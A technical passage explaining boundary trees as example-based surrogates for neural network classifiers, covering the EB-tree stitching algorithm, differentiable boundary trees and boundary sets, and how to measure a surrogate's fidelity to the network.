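Sorting alone can still produce long edges, because two examples may both be close to the boundary but at opposite ends of it. For example, the outputs (0.52, 0.47, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.47, 0.52) are each 0.035 from the boundary, one where class 1 meets class 2 and the other where class 3 meets class 2. If these are the first two examples in the order, the tree joins them with an edge of length 0.72. The user then sees a class 1 picture beside a class 3 picture, although the network gave each picture a probability of only 0.01 of belonging to the other's class. A class 2 example at (0.47, 0.52, 0.01) would be a much better partner for the first, since it is only 0.07 away. Wu and colleagues also point out that a sorted tree may discard useful examples farther along the boundary because it already holds one with the same label.

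Their remedy, the boundary stitching algorithm, looks for partners of this kind:

1. Sort the training examples into a queue, nearest to the boundary first. Remove the first one and make it the root of the tree. This is the current example.
2. Search for the 32 training examples whose softmax outputs are closest to that of the current example.
3. If any of the 32 belongs to the current example's runner-up class, take the first such example as the candidate. Otherwise, take the next example from the queue.
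4. Search the tree with the candidate. If the final node has a different label, add the candidate as its child and make it the new current example. If the labels match, discard the candidate and keep the same current example.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the queue is empty.

Finding the exact 32 nearest neighbours would require comparing the current example with every other one. Wu and colleagues instead use locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts examples into buckets so that nearby ones are likely to share a bucket. The search then looks only at examples in the same bucket, so it may miss some neighbours. They describe the computation needed to build the tree as trivial compared with that needed to train the network.

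The runner-up rule suits softmax space, where the runner-up class always has the nearest boundary. It also tends to find pairs that are nearly mirror images, as in the example above, and such pairs make the tree's prediction change where the network's does. But the rule only chooses which example to try next, and the tree search then chooses its parent. That parent may not be the current example, so a short edge is likely but not certain.

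The pseudocode that Wu and colleagues published can loop forever, so anyone implementing the algorithm will need to correct it. It removes an example from the queue only when taking it from the front, so a candidate found by the neighbour search stays in the queue. If the tree already gives that candidate the right label, the current example does not change, and the next search returns the same candidate. The simplest correction is to remove each candidate from both the queue and the hash tables after trying it.

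### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Wu and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, and on CIFAR-10 with a recurrent convolutional network. They compared each EB-tree with ordinary boundary trees built from the same softmax outputs, taken in random order. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations.

| Dataset | Model | Error (%) | Fidelity (%) | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
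| MNIST | Network | 0.56 | 100 | none |
| MNIST | Random-order tree | 1.02 (0.14) | 99.39 (0.11) | 263 (39) |
| MNIST | EB-tree | 0.59 | 99.72 | 102 |
| CIFAR-10 | Network | 7.10 | 100 | none |
| CIFAR-10 | Random-order tree | 8.54 (0.31) | 98.89 (0.19) | 392 (42) |
| CIFAR-10 | EB-tree | 7.23 | 99.56 | 119 |

The EB-tree's clearest gain is in size, with 61 per cent fewer nodes than the average random-order tree on MNIST and 70 per cent fewer on CIFAR-10. It stores about one in 590 of the MNIST training images and one in 420 of the CIFAR-10 ones. Its fidelity is also higher, and falls short of 100 per cent by less than half as much as the average random-order tree's on both datasets. These differences in size and fidelity are all at least three standard deviations, so a lucky random order is unlikely to match the EB-tree. Wu and colleagues do not say how many random orders they tried.

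However, the random-order trees were already very good. Those built on the softmax outputs of LeNet-5 had about a tenth as many nodes as Zoran and colleagues' tree, which was built on the hidden layer of an ordinary digit classifier. Their error was only 0.46 points above the network's, compared with 3.1 points for Zoran and colleagues' tree. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the improvement came from the softmax output and a better classifier, and that careful ordering contributed less.

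A tree can also reach high fidelity in softmax space without examples near the boundary, since a few very confident ones can be enough. The stronger argument for storing examples near the boundary is that the two pictures joined by an edge should then resemble each other. A useful control would be to grow a tree from the most confident examples first. If it matched the EB-tree's fidelity, the only benefit of sorting by nearness to the boundary would be the closer resemblance between joined pictures.

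The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of sorting and stitching, since the EB-tree uses both and the control uses neither. Testing a tree with sorting alone would show whether stitching is worth the extra work, and testing a tree sorted by the exact distance would show whether the separator is worth its extra work. Both datasets contain small images in ten classes, and Wu and colleagues report results for only one network on each. With a thousand classes, the boundary has many more parts, and it is not clear how many examples a tree would need to cover them.

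It is also unclear whether the nodes carry the network's predictions or the dataset's labels. The pseudocode takes the network's predictions as input, and Wu and colleagues mention training pictures of birds that appear on the aeroplane side of a boundary because of the network's errors. But they also report finding digits in the tree whose dataset labels are wrong, which suggests that the nodes carry those labels. The two accounts are compatible if the network learned to reproduce the wrong labels.

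The choice between the dataset's labels and the network's predictions matters when the network misclassifies a training example. Suppose the network's output for an example of class 1 is (0.2, 0.8), which is well inside the region it assigns to class 2. If the example keeps its dataset label, the tree may return class 1 for nearby queries that the network assigns to class 2. Someone building a tree to copy the network should therefore use the network's predictions as labels, and keep the original labels for the user to see.

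### Simpler selection rules and their cost

Two years after the EB-tree paper, Flores-Velazco and Mount proposed the Relaxed Selective Subset (RSS), a rule that also favours examples near the boundary but needs neither a separator nor a stitching-style neighbour search. RSS measures the distance from each training example to the nearest example of any other class, then sorts the examples by that distance, smallest first. It goes through them in that order and keeps each one unless the store already holds an example closer to it than that distance.

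Like Hart's rule, RSS always produces a consistent subset. It discards an example only if some stored example is closer to it than any example of another class, so that stored example must share its class. The result does not depend on the original order of the data. Flores-Velazco and Mount also prove an upper limit on the number of examples RSS keeps. This limit depends on the number of dimensions and on how many different examples are another example's nearest neighbour from a different class. The running time grows with the square of the number of training examples. On the four two-class examples, RSS keeps 0.58 and 0.40, the same pair as the sorted tree.

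A boundary tree can lose consistency because its search may miss the nearest stored example. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) notes that boundary trees and forests still lack theoretical guarantees. With only about a hundred stored examples, a builder could compare a query with all of them instead of searching the tree. Adikari and Draper, discussing trees with fewer than 30 nodes, similarly argue that the efficiency of a tree search matters only when the store is large. The main reason to keep the tree structure in an EB-tree is the path it provides.

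Storing only examples near the boundary makes confident queries harder to classify safely when the search for the nearest neighbour is approximate. Flores-Velazco and Mount (2020), in *Coresets for the Nearest-Neighbor Rule*, measure this safety with chromatic density. They take a query's distance to the nearest example whose class differs from its nearest neighbour's, divide it by the distance to that neighbour, and subtract 1. If the density is 0.5, the search can return an example up to 50 per cent farther away than the true nearest neighbour without changing the predicted class.

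With all four examples available, a query at p = 0.98 is 0.03 from its nearest neighbour, at 0.95, and 0.58 from the nearest example of the other class, so its density is about 18. If only the examples at 0.58 and 0.40 remain, the nearest neighbour is 0.40 away and the nearest example of the other class is still 0.58 away, so the density falls to 0.45. An exact search still gives the right answer, but an approximate one has far less room for error, even though the network classifies this query with very high confidence.

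Flores-Velazco and Mount restore some of that room with a stricter requirement. The distance from each training example to its nearest stored example must be less than 1/(1 + α) times its distance to the nearest example of another class, where the builder chooses α. They prove that if α = 2/ε, an exact search of the stored examples gives the same class as the full training set for every query whose original density was at least ε. Raising α extends the guarantee to more queries but usually means storing more examples. With α = 1, the four-example set needs a third stored example. If the examples are processed in the same order as before, this is 0.95, which brings the density of the query at 0.98 back to about 18. A builder who wants this guarantee in softmax space will therefore have to keep some of the confident examples that the EB-tree's ordering tends to leave out.

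## Training the network to suit the tree

Someone who can change the network can train it so that straight-line distances between its representations suit a boundary tree. Yedidia (2017), who helped develop the boundary tree method, said in his talk *The Boundary Forest Algorithm* that the method's biggest issue was the need for a good measure of distance. He pointed listeners to Zoran and colleagues, who had found a way to learn one.

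### Turning the search into probabilities

A network learns by making small changes to its weights that reduce the loss. The ordinary tree search gives it nothing to work with, because a small change in the representation usually leaves the final node, and so the label, exactly as it was. Zoran and colleagues therefore gave each possible move a probability that varies smoothly with distance. When the search is at node i, it can stay there or move to one of the node's children. The probability that it chooses node j for a query y is

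exp(−d(j, y)) / (the sum of exp(−d(k, y)) over node i and all its children k)

where d is the straight-line distance between representations. This is the softmax function again, applied to negative distances, so closer nodes get higher probabilities. The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its moves.

A complete prediction would average over every possible path, which takes a lot of computation. Zoran and colleagues follow only the path that the ordinary search would take. They then combine the labels of the node from which the search makes its last move and all of that node's children, weighting each label by its node's probability. The parent has to be included because, with two classes, all the children of a node share a label, so without the parent the combined labels would always be the same.

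The four-point tree from earlier illustrates the arithmetic. Its root is (0,0) of class A, with B children at (4,0) and (0,3), and an A at (3,4) below (4,0). A query at (4,3) is 5 from the root, 3 from (4,0) and 4 from (0,3), which gives probabilities of 0.09 for staying at the root, 0.67 for moving to (4,0) and 0.24 for moving to (0,3). The search moves to (4,0), which is 3 from the query, while its child is 1.41 away. The probabilities are now 0.17 for staying and 0.83 for moving to (3,4). The path's probability is 0.67 × 0.83, or about 0.55, and the vote is 0.83 for A and 0.17 for B. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right class, so it is 0.19 if the query is an A and 1.77 if it is a B.

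Adding a node to a tree is an all-or-nothing step, which gradient descent cannot handle. Training therefore alternates between two jobs:

1. Discard the old tree and grow a new one from a small batch of training examples, using the network's current representations.
2. Hold that tree fixed and adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss on new examples.

The process repeats until the loss stops changing much. On MNIST, each round used 1,000 images to grow the tree and another 1,000 to adjust the network, one at a time.

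### How small the trees become

Zoran and colleagues first tried the method on two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, one per class. The trained network separated the crescents into two clusters, and a tree with two nodes then classified every training and test point correctly. Such a tree explains almost nothing, though, because all queries with the same predicted class get the same path.

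On MNIST, a tree grown from all 60,000 training images on the learned representation had 202 nodes and an error of 1.85 per cent, compared with 2,906 nodes and 5.5 per cent on an ordinarily trained network's representation. A tree grown from only 1,000 images had about 25 nodes, and its error was still below 2 per cent. A user can look over this whole tree at once, which is hardly possible with 2,906 nodes. Some of its classes, such as 4, have a single typical example, while other nodes hold cropped or distorted digits.

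A tree can be small even without retraining the network. The EB-tree for MNIST, built on an unmodified network, needed only 102 nodes.

### Why the path drops out of the loss

The formula looks as though it trains the whole path, but it trains only the end. Write R for the product of the probabilities of all the moves before the last one, and W_c for the total vote for class c. The score for class c is R × W_c. To turn the scores into probabilities that add up to one, Zoran and colleagues divide each by their sum:

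R·W_c / (R·W_1 + R·W_2 + …) = W_c / (W_1 + W_2 + …)

R is the same for every class, so it cancels when the scores are divided by their sum. Suppose the last vote is 0.8 for class A and 0.2 for class B. The scores are 0.40 and 0.10 if R is 0.5, and 0.008 and 0.002 if R is 0.01. Dividing by the sum gives 0.8 and 0.2 in both cases. Adikari and Draper pointed this out a year after the original paper, which does not mention it.

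Each training example therefore adjusts the network only through the nodes that vote on it. Nodes near the root still get some training, from examples whose search ends there, but the loss never rewards a sensible route through the tree. This matters to anyone who reads the route as an explanation.

Keeping R would not have helped much. It would add −log R to the loss, and the network could reduce that term by moving each example closer to the path it already follows, even if the path leads to the wrong class.

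A more serious problem arises when the search ends in the wrong part of the tree. In a seminar report on the method, Benedikt Kersjes (2018) notes that with more than two classes, the right class may have no voters. For example, the search for a 7 might end at a 4 whose only children are two 9s. The probability of a 7 is then zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and Zoran and colleagues do not explain how they deal with this. Adding a tiny constant to every probability would avoid the infinity, but no small change to the network's weights can raise the vote for a class with no voters. The network would therefore still learn nothing from these examples, which are the ones it most needs to learn from.

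### Boundary sets

Adikari and Draper concluded that training did not need a tree, since searching a tree with fewer than 30 nodes saves little time. Training is meant to find a good representation, and a tree can be built on it afterwards.

They replaced the tree with a boundary set, which consists of the examples that a single pass of Hart's condensed nearest neighbour rule keeps. An example joins the set only if its nearest neighbour in the set has a different label. Every member then votes on each new training example with a weight proportional to exp(−d/σ), where d is the distance between the two and σ is a number the builder chooses.

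The four points, taken in their original order, all enter the boundary set. With σ equal to 1, the vote on the query at (4,3) is 0.79 for A and 0.21 for B. The tree gave 0.83 and 0.17 because its last vote left out the examples at (0,0) and (0,3). A boundary set also avoids the problem of classes without voters, because the first example of each class in the batch always joins, since no example already in the set has its label.

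The value of σ controls how far apart the network must push the classes before the votes become decisive. If σ is 1, moving a stored example 0.69 units farther away halves its weight relative to the others. Adikari and Draper used a σ of 60 for boundary sets, which raises that distance to about 42 units.

Adikari and Draper also argue that examples near the boundary make the best voters for training. If a query has many close neighbours of its own class, the right class might get 99 per cent of the vote, for a loss of 0.01. If the voters all lie near the boundary, the right class might get 60 per cent, for a loss of 0.51, so training pushes the network much harder to separate the classes. This is plausible, but they did not compare boundary examples with a random set of the same size.

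Later work suggests that randomly chosen examples can work well. In *Revisiting Nearest Neighbor for Tabular Data*, Ye, Yin and colleagues (2024) trained networks with nearly the same vote, using squared distances and a random subset of the training examples as the voters at each step. Across 300 tabular datasets, their method, ModernNCA, ranked first for classification and just behind CatBoost, a leading method based on decision trees, for predicting quantities. Sampling the voters at random saved time and improved results on new data. However, ModernNCA predicts from a weighted vote of the whole training set, so it does not give users a small set of examples to inspect.

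### A stronger baseline

Zoran and colleagues reported that their tree had an error of 1.85 per cent on MNIST, against 2.4 per cent for an ordinary network of similar design. This would be a remarkable result, since it would mean that a classifier could be both inspectable and more accurate.

In an early attempt to reproduce this result, the ordinary network did better. Adikari's notes, in the code repository *differentiable boundary trees*, give an error of 1.84 per cent for the ordinary network and 2.48 per cent for the neighbour-based method. The attempt differed from the original in using a boundary set and squared distances. According to the notes, ordinary distances made the software return invalid numbers after a few rounds of training. The gradient of a square root involves dividing by that root, which approaches zero as training draws two examples of a class together. Squaring the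 distance avoids the division, and adding a small constant before taking the root also works.

Adikari and Draper then compared the methods more thoroughly, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a harder collection of clothing pictures in the same format. They tried two versions of the differentiable tree. With *frozen nodes*, each gradient step treats the stored examples' representations as constants and accounts only for how the new example moves. With *moving nodes*, it also accounts for how the stored examples move. To test each neighbour-based method, they grew a single boundary tree from all 60,000 training images, using the finished representation.

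| Method | MNIST error (%) | MNIST nodes | Fashion-MNIST error (%) | Fashion-MNIST nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.48 | none | 9.8 | none |
| Differentiable tree, frozen nodes | 2.23 | 220 | 14.2 | 505 |
| Differentiable tree, moving nodes | 1.71 | 46 | 10.9 | 31 |
| Boundary set | 1.52 | 29 | 10.3 | 26 |

The ordinary network has the lowest error on both datasets, so the tree's earlier advantage was probably due to a weak baseline. Zoran and colleagues do not give the exact design of the network they compared against, and its error of 2.4 per cent is well above both of the later figures. The boundary set's error is very close to the ordinary network's. On MNIST they differ by four images out of 10,000, which is too few to be meaningful.

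The boundary set's lead over the differentiable tree is harder to interpret. Adikari and Draper tuned each method separately, so the two versions of the tree differ in σ (1 for frozen nodes, 60 for moving nodes) as well as in how they treat the stored examples. The boundary set used smaller batches and a higher learning rate than either version of the tree. Adikari and Draper report one figure for each method, without repeated runs, and they used the test error to decide when to stop training, which makes all the errors look slightly lower than they would be on fresh data. Their 2019 conference slides leave out the version with moving nodes, which makes the improvement look larger than it does in the full table.

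It is unclear which version Zoran and colleagues used. Adikari and Draper believe they used frozen nodes, and the similar tree sizes, 220 and 202 nodes, support this. But the original paper describes training through the stored examples as well, and its error of 1.85 per cent is closer to the result for moving nodes.

### The batching problem

All these experiments used small grey images, largely because of the tree search. Graphics processors are fast because they perform the same operations on many examples at once, which is called batching. But one image's path through the tree may have two moves and the next image's five, with a different number of children at each node. So Zoran and colleagues had to build a separate computation graph (the sequence of operations that the software runs and differentiates) for every image. They report that this made batching very inefficient and ruled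 out training on larger collections such as ImageNet.

They hoped that TensorFlow Fold would help. *Deep Learning with Dynamic Computation Graphs* (2017) introduced this tool and shows that it can spare programmers from batching by hand when each input needs a different graph. But *Improving the Expressiveness of Deep Learning Frameworks with Recursion* (2018) notes that Fold cannot express a model whose structure depends on values computed along the way. A boundary tree is such a model, because the next move depends on distances that the network has just produced. A programmer could find all the paths in a preliminary run and then give Fold the finished structures, but this would mean processing each image twice. Another option was DyNet, a library that also batches operations automatically. It ran faster than Fold on a tree-structured language model in *On-the-fly Operation Batching in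 Dynamic Computation Graphs* (2017). It also let programmers write the steps through a boundary tree in ordinary Python.

The cancellation of R allows a simpler method. Because only the last vote matters, Adikari and Draper did not need a new graph for each image, even in their version of the tree method. The number of voters still varied, however, which made batching impractical. With a boundary set, every example in a batch is compared with the same voters, so the processor can calculate all the distances as one table. Adikari and Draper report that this dramatically reduced the time needed to reach a given error.

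Wu, Efros and Yu (2018) had meanwhile applied the same kind of vote to ImageNet in *Improving Generalization via Scalable Neighborhood Component Analysis*, letting all of the roughly one million training images vote. Recomputing every representation at each step would be far too slow, so they stored the most recent ones and updated each when its image next came up. Their gradient steps treat the stored representations as constants, much as the version with frozen nodes does, so this shortcut does not rule out good results. The method added about 30 per cent to the training time.

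Their ResNet50, a standard image classifier, reached 76.67 per cent accuracy with a vote among 30 neighbours, against 76.01 per cent for the same design with an ordinary softmax layer. But a boundary tree takes its answer from one final node, and with a single neighbour the accuracy was 74.34 per cent. Without the special training it was 71.35 per cent, so training for neighbours recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost by relying on one example.

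### What retraining gives up

After retraining, the tree's prediction can no longer differ from that of a separate classifier, because the tree is the classifier. The network supplies only the representation, and the tree uses it to choose the class, so the path through the tree records comparisons that the system really made. How the network turned the pixels into that representation is still unexplained.

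The drawback of training a network to suit the tree is that the tree explains the new network, not one already in use. If a hospital's network has flagged a scan and a doctor asks why, the tree can show how a newly trained network would classify the scan, which may differ from how the old one did. Retraining also requires the training data and control over the network, and people examining somebody else's model often have neither.

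The boundary-set tree and the ordinary network can be similarly accurate yet give different answers on individual images. On MNIST, the tree was wrong on 1.52 per cent of images and the network on 1.48 per cent, so they could disagree on between 0.04 and 3 per cent of them. On Fashion-MNIST the range is 0.5 to 20.1 per cent. Adikari and Draper do not report how often the two actually disagreed, but Wu, Efros and Yu found that their model and the ordinary one gave different answers on 15 per cent of the ImageNet validation images. Some of that disagreement may come simply from training a second network, but they do not report how often two ordinary networks would disagree.

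Training for a very small tree may also make its pictures less relevant. Adikari and Draper observe that the learned representation discards a lot of information unrelated to the labels. If the tree holds a single 4, the network reduces its loss by drawing every 4 towards that example, however differently people write them. This pressure is weaker when a prediction uses many neighbours, because an image only needs to be close to some examples of its own class. In the ImageNet experiment, most images depended on about 100 to 500 neighbours, out of roughly 1,000 images per class.

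To test how much detail a representation keeps, Wu, Efros and Yu trained on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and then used nearest neighbours to sort the images into its 100 finer classes. Accuracy was 62.32 per cent with their representation and 54.17 per cent with an ordinary network's, although the two were equally good at the broad categories. Training with many voters and selecting the tree's few examples afterwards is therefore probably the better way to match each query with a picture of the same kind of thing.

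A less drastic option is to keep the network's own output but train the network to be easier to imitate. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) does this with ordinary decision trees. During training, it fits a tree to the network's yes-or-no predictions and penalises the network if the tree is complex. The network still makes the decisions and the tree is still a surrogate, but this too requires changing the network.

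Someone who cannot change the original network could train a second one with a boundary set, using the original's predictions as labels. The resulting tree would be a surrogate for the original, but its distances would be measured in the second network's representation. Neither Zoran and colleagues nor Adikari and Draper tried this, so anyone who does would have to measure how often the tree's predictions match the original network's.

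## Measuring how closely the tree follows the network

The simplest measure of fidelity is the share of test images on which the tree and the network choose the same class. Wu and colleagues instead score the EB-tree by its F-measure, treating the network's predictions as the right answers. For a single class, precision is the share of the images the tree puts in that class that the network puts there too. Recall is the share of the images the network puts in the class that the tree also puts there. The F-measure combines the two:

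F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With ten classes, one can calculate the F-measure by pooling the counts across classes or by averaging ten separate F-measures. Pooling gives exactly the agreement rate between the tree and the network, because each disagreement counts once against precision (in the class the tree chose) and once against recall (in the class the network chose). Averaging can give a slightly different number. Wu and colleagues do not say which method they used.

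The arithmetic below treats their fidelity scores as simple agreement over 10,000 test images per dataset, an approximation that fails for one row of their results. On CIFAR-10, the random-order trees' error rate is 1.44 percentage points above the network's, so the trees must disagree with the network on at least 1.44 per cent of images. Agreement can therefore be at most 98.56 per cent, but the published fidelity is 98.89 per cent. Either the score is not simple agreement, or the error rates and fidelity score come from different images, or one of the figures is wrong. The EB-tree's figures are consistent in this respect.

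### What a list of true labels would score

If the list of true labels were used as a surrogate for the network, its fidelity would equal the network's accuracy, because the list agrees with the network exactly when the network is right. On MNIST, where the network misclassifies 56 images, the list would score 99.44 per cent despite containing no information about the network.

The EB-tree's 99.72 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because it means about 28 disagreements with the network, against 56 for the list of true labels. If all 28 fell on images that the network gets wrong, the tree would reproduce only the other 28 of the network's errors. On CIFAR-10 the network gets 710 images wrong, so the list would agree with it on only 92.90 per cent of images. The EB-tree scores 99.56 per cent, or about 44 disagreements, so it must reproduce at least 666 of the 710 errors. The CIFAR-10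 tree has lower fidelity, but the evidence that it follows the network and not just the true labels is much stronger.

The tree's own error rate narrows these limits. On MNIST the tree errs on 59 images. Let s be the number of images on which both give the same wrong answer, u the number on which they give different wrong answers, v the number on which only the network is wrong, and w the number on which only the tree is wrong. Then

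- s + u + v = 56
- s + u + w = 59
- u + v + w = 28

Subtracting the first line from the second gives w = v + 3. Putting that into the third gives u + 2v = 25, and the first line then gives s = 31 + v. Since neither u nor v can be negative, v is between 0 and 12, so the tree reproduces between 31 and 43 of the network's 56 errors. For CIFAR-10, where the tree misclassifies 723 images, the same steps show that it reproduces between 679 and 694 of the network's 710 errors.

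The average random-order tree on MNIST has a fidelity of 99.39 per cent, slightly lower than that of the list of true labels. By the same calculation, however, it reproduces between 41 and 48 of the network's errors, probably more than the EB-tree does. Its extra disagreements with the network are mostly on images that the network gets right and the tree gets wrong. This comparison is uncertain because the random-order figures for CIFAR-10 are inconsistent, but it shows that the tree with the higher fidelity may not reproduce more of the network's mistakes.

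The rate at which a tree and a network disagree is at least the difference between their error rates, so a tree with more than twice the network's error rate must agree with the network less often than the list does. For example, the tree that Zoran and colleagues built on the hidden layer of an ordinary digit classifier disagreed with that network on at least 3.1 per cent of images, while the list would have disagreed on 2.4 per cent.

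A retrained copy of the network would probably score about the same as the list. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same design twice on the same data, changing only the randomness in training. They found that the rate at which the two networks disagreed on test data was a good estimate of their error rate. If this holds for the MNIST network, a retrained copy would agree with the original on about 99.4 per cent of images. A tree that agrees with the network no more often than that has captured little that is specific to it.

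### Correcting for accuracy

Researchers who compare classifiers face the same problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, note that two independent models with 90 per cent accuracy will agree on at least 81 per cent of cases by chance. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, concludes that raw overlap mostly reflects accuracy.

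A common correction is error consistency. It takes the share of images that both models get right or both get wrong, and compares it with the share expected if their errors were unrelated:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If the accuracies are a and b, the expected share is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that when the accuracies are equal, κ is the share of responses that one model copies from the other, assuming it responds independently the rest of the time. They also prove that κ is zero whenever exactly one model is perfect, so the list of true labels would score zero.

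However, κ does not depend on which wrong answer a model gives, as Goel and colleagues note, and this matters for a tree that is supposed to copy a network. For the EB-tree on MNIST, the expected share is 0.9886. If v is 0, the tree is wrong on all 56 images that the network gets wrong, and κ is 0.97, but the tree gives the network's answer on only 31 of them. If v is 12, the tree gives the network's answer on 43 of them, but κ falls to 0.76.

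Cohen's kappa, which applies the same correction to the predicted classes themselves, does not help either. With ten equally common classes, the agreement expected by chance is only about 10 per cent, so the correction lowers the EB-tree's score on MNIST only from 0.9972 to 0.9969. Counting how many of the network's errors a surrogate reproduces is a simpler and more informative way to judge it.

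### A better protocol

The measures below need only three labels for each test image: the tree's answer t, the network's answer f and the true label y. The symbol # means "the number of test images for which", and N is the number of test images.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Overall agreement | A = #(t = f) / N |
| Agreement on the network's errors | #(t = f and f ≠ y) / #(f ≠ y) |
| Gain over the true labels | 1 − #(t ≠ f) / #(f ≠ y) |
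| Agreement at a given distance from the boundary | #(t = f, image in band) / #(image in band) |
| Agreement for class c | #(t = f = c) / #(f = c) |
| Gain over one confident example per class | A − (agreement of those examples with f) |
| Spread over R builds | √(sum of (A_r − mean A)² / (R − 1)) |

The gain over the true labels is 0.50 for the EB-tree on MNIST and 0.94 on CIFAR-10. It is zero for the list itself and −0.09 for the average random-order tree on MNIST. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists the fraction in the formula as error-corrected disagreement.

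Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, advise against using human-provided labels to judge whether an explanation is faithful, because such labels favour explanations that match what people think the model should do. The protocol mostly avoids this problem because it uses the true labels only to find the images the network misclassifies, where a tree cannot match both the network and the true label.

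A builder can sort test images into bands by (p₁ − p₂)/√2, their distance from the boundary in softmax space. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 MNIST images lie in the band nearest the boundary and all 28 disagreements fall there. Agreement is then 90.7 per cent in that band and 100 per cent elsewhere. If 3,000 of another user's 10,000 images lay in the nearest band, the same tree would disagree with the network about 280 times, and its fidelity would drop to 97.2 per cent. Reporting agreement for each band lets users estimate the tree's fidelity on their own data.

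An average can also hide low agreement on one class. If the network classifies 1,000 images as 9 and all 28 disagreements are among them, agreement for that class is only 97.2 per cent. The formula in the table gives the class's recall. A builder should report precision as well, because it falls when the tree wrongly puts images in a class.

A simple baseline keeps the training image with the highest probability for each class and gives every test image the label of the nearest one. In softmax space, these ten examples should copy the network almost perfectly, because the corner nearest to an output always belongs to the predicted class. They would probably beat the EB-tree, which needs 102 examples to reach 99.72 per cent, but Wu and colleagues do not report this comparison. In a hidden layer the result is less predictable, and a tree that clearly beats the ten examples there has benefited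 from its choice of additional examples.

Wu and colleagues report how much fidelity varied among their random-order trees but give no spread for the EB-tree. Its sorted order is fixed once the network is trained, but a builder could still repeat the build with different random hash functions, or with a random tenth of the training images left out. Fidelity alone may not show how much the resulting trees differ. Two trees that each disagree with the network on 28 images have the same fidelity, yet could disagree with each other on as many as 56. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* describes a measure that would show this difference, called ambiguity, which is the share of images on which at least two models in a group disagree.

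The choice of test images also adds uncertainty. Klein and colleagues recommend estimating it by bootstrapping: draw N test images at random with replacement, recalculate the score, repeat many times, and report the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of results. The range is wide when errors are rare. If the MNIST tree reproduced 37 of the 56 errors, or 66 per cent, the normal approximation would give a range of about 54 to 78 per cent. If the CIFAR-10 tree reproduced 686 of 710, or 97 per cent, the range would be about 95 to 98 per cent.

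### Faithful surrogates that miss the target

Eshbaugh's linear surrogates show that a surrogate can match a network closely and still lose the network's accuracy advantage over a simpler model. R² is the share of the variation in one set of numbers that another set accounts for. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. On data about medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92. Against the real costs, the surrogate scored only 0.67, while the network scored 0.87 and an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the data scored 0.78.

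That last drop is suspiciously large. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits, evaluated on the data used to fit them, the gap between them (0.11) would be the extra share of the variation that a linear correction to the network could explain. The correction would raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. Such a simple correction is unlikely to help a trained network that much, so part of the drop probably comes from how Eshbaugh fitted or tested the models. The general point still holds, because the surrogate can lack the network's advantage even if it is no worse than the ordinary linear model.

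Eshbaugh's other main experiment used California house prices. The network and its surrogate were trained on the middle 80 per cent of the income range and tested on the top and bottom tenths. In the bottom tenth, the surrogate's fidelity, or match with the network, fell from about 0.65 to 0.29. In the top tenth, fidelity stayed at about 0.65, but the network's own typical error rose from 0.52 to 0.93, and the surrogate, which had been clearly less accurate than the network, became more accurate than it. The network's loss of accuracy therefore did not show up in the fidelity score.

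Boundary trees are less exposed to the problem in the insurance data because they start from numbers that the network has already computed, whereas a linear surrogate uses the raw features. The EB-tree's error is within 0.13 points of the network's on both datasets, so it keeps nearly all of the network's advantage. The lesson from the house prices still applies, because a tree can faithfully copy a failing network. A builder therefore needs to report accuracy alongside fidelity, and to measure both again when the data change.

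*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) gives another reason to repeat the measurement. It compared trained models with simplified versions, made for example by compressing some of the models' internal representations. Each simplified version behaved similarly to its original on familiar kinds of data but differed more on new kinds, such as programming languages absent from training.

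A tree's accuracy also doesn't show how closely it follows the network. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that networks trained to copy other networks often gave very different predictions from the originals, even when they were large enough to match them perfectly. When both networks had the same design, the copy's failure to match was associated with better performance on new data.

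### Errors near the case being explained

A user who asks about one image cares how well the tree follows the network near that image. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, tested whether an overall score can hide such local errors. He trained a network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and chose 50 locations where its predicted probability for each class was between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each location he scattered 3,000 random points and fitted a simple logistic model to the network's predictions. He then compared the logistic model with the network on 4,500 new points.

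The squared difference between the two models' probabilities averaged 0.0536 over all the new points. It averaged 0.1094, about twice as much, over the points within 0.3 units of the chosen location. Only 4.3 per cent of the points were that close, so they hardly affected the overall average.

Burger also defines a score that compares the surrogate with a simple reference:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's disagreement with the network) / (reference's disagreement with the network)

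A skill of 1 means the surrogate agrees perfectly with the network, and 0 means it does no better than the reference. Burger's reference always gave the network's average probability in the neighbourhood. The surrogates' average skill relative to this reference was 0.742 overall but only 0.258 close to the chosen locations. The gain over the true labels in the protocol above uses the same formula on class labels, with the true labels as the reference.

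These surrogates were logistic models fitted separately around each location, all of them on the network's boundary, where a simple model has the most trouble. A boundary tree is a single model for all inputs, so the figures do not apply to it, but the method does. For each query, a builder can take the 50 nearest test images in the network's representation and use the network's most common answer among them as the reference. Suppose the network calls 48 of them cats and 2 dogs, and the tree calls them all cats. The tree agrees with the network on 96 per cent, but its skill is zero. If the network splits them 26 to 24 and the tree disagrees on 6, agreement is only 88 per cent but skill is 0.75. Only the second result shows that the tree follows the network's boundary.

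The result depends on the size of the neighbourhood the builder chooses. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured the error of LIME, which fits a linear model to a classifier's outputs around one input. For one wine classifier, the error was 0.009 in the narrowest neighbourhood and 0.848 in the widest. A builder should therefore fix the size before looking at the results, or report results for several sizes.

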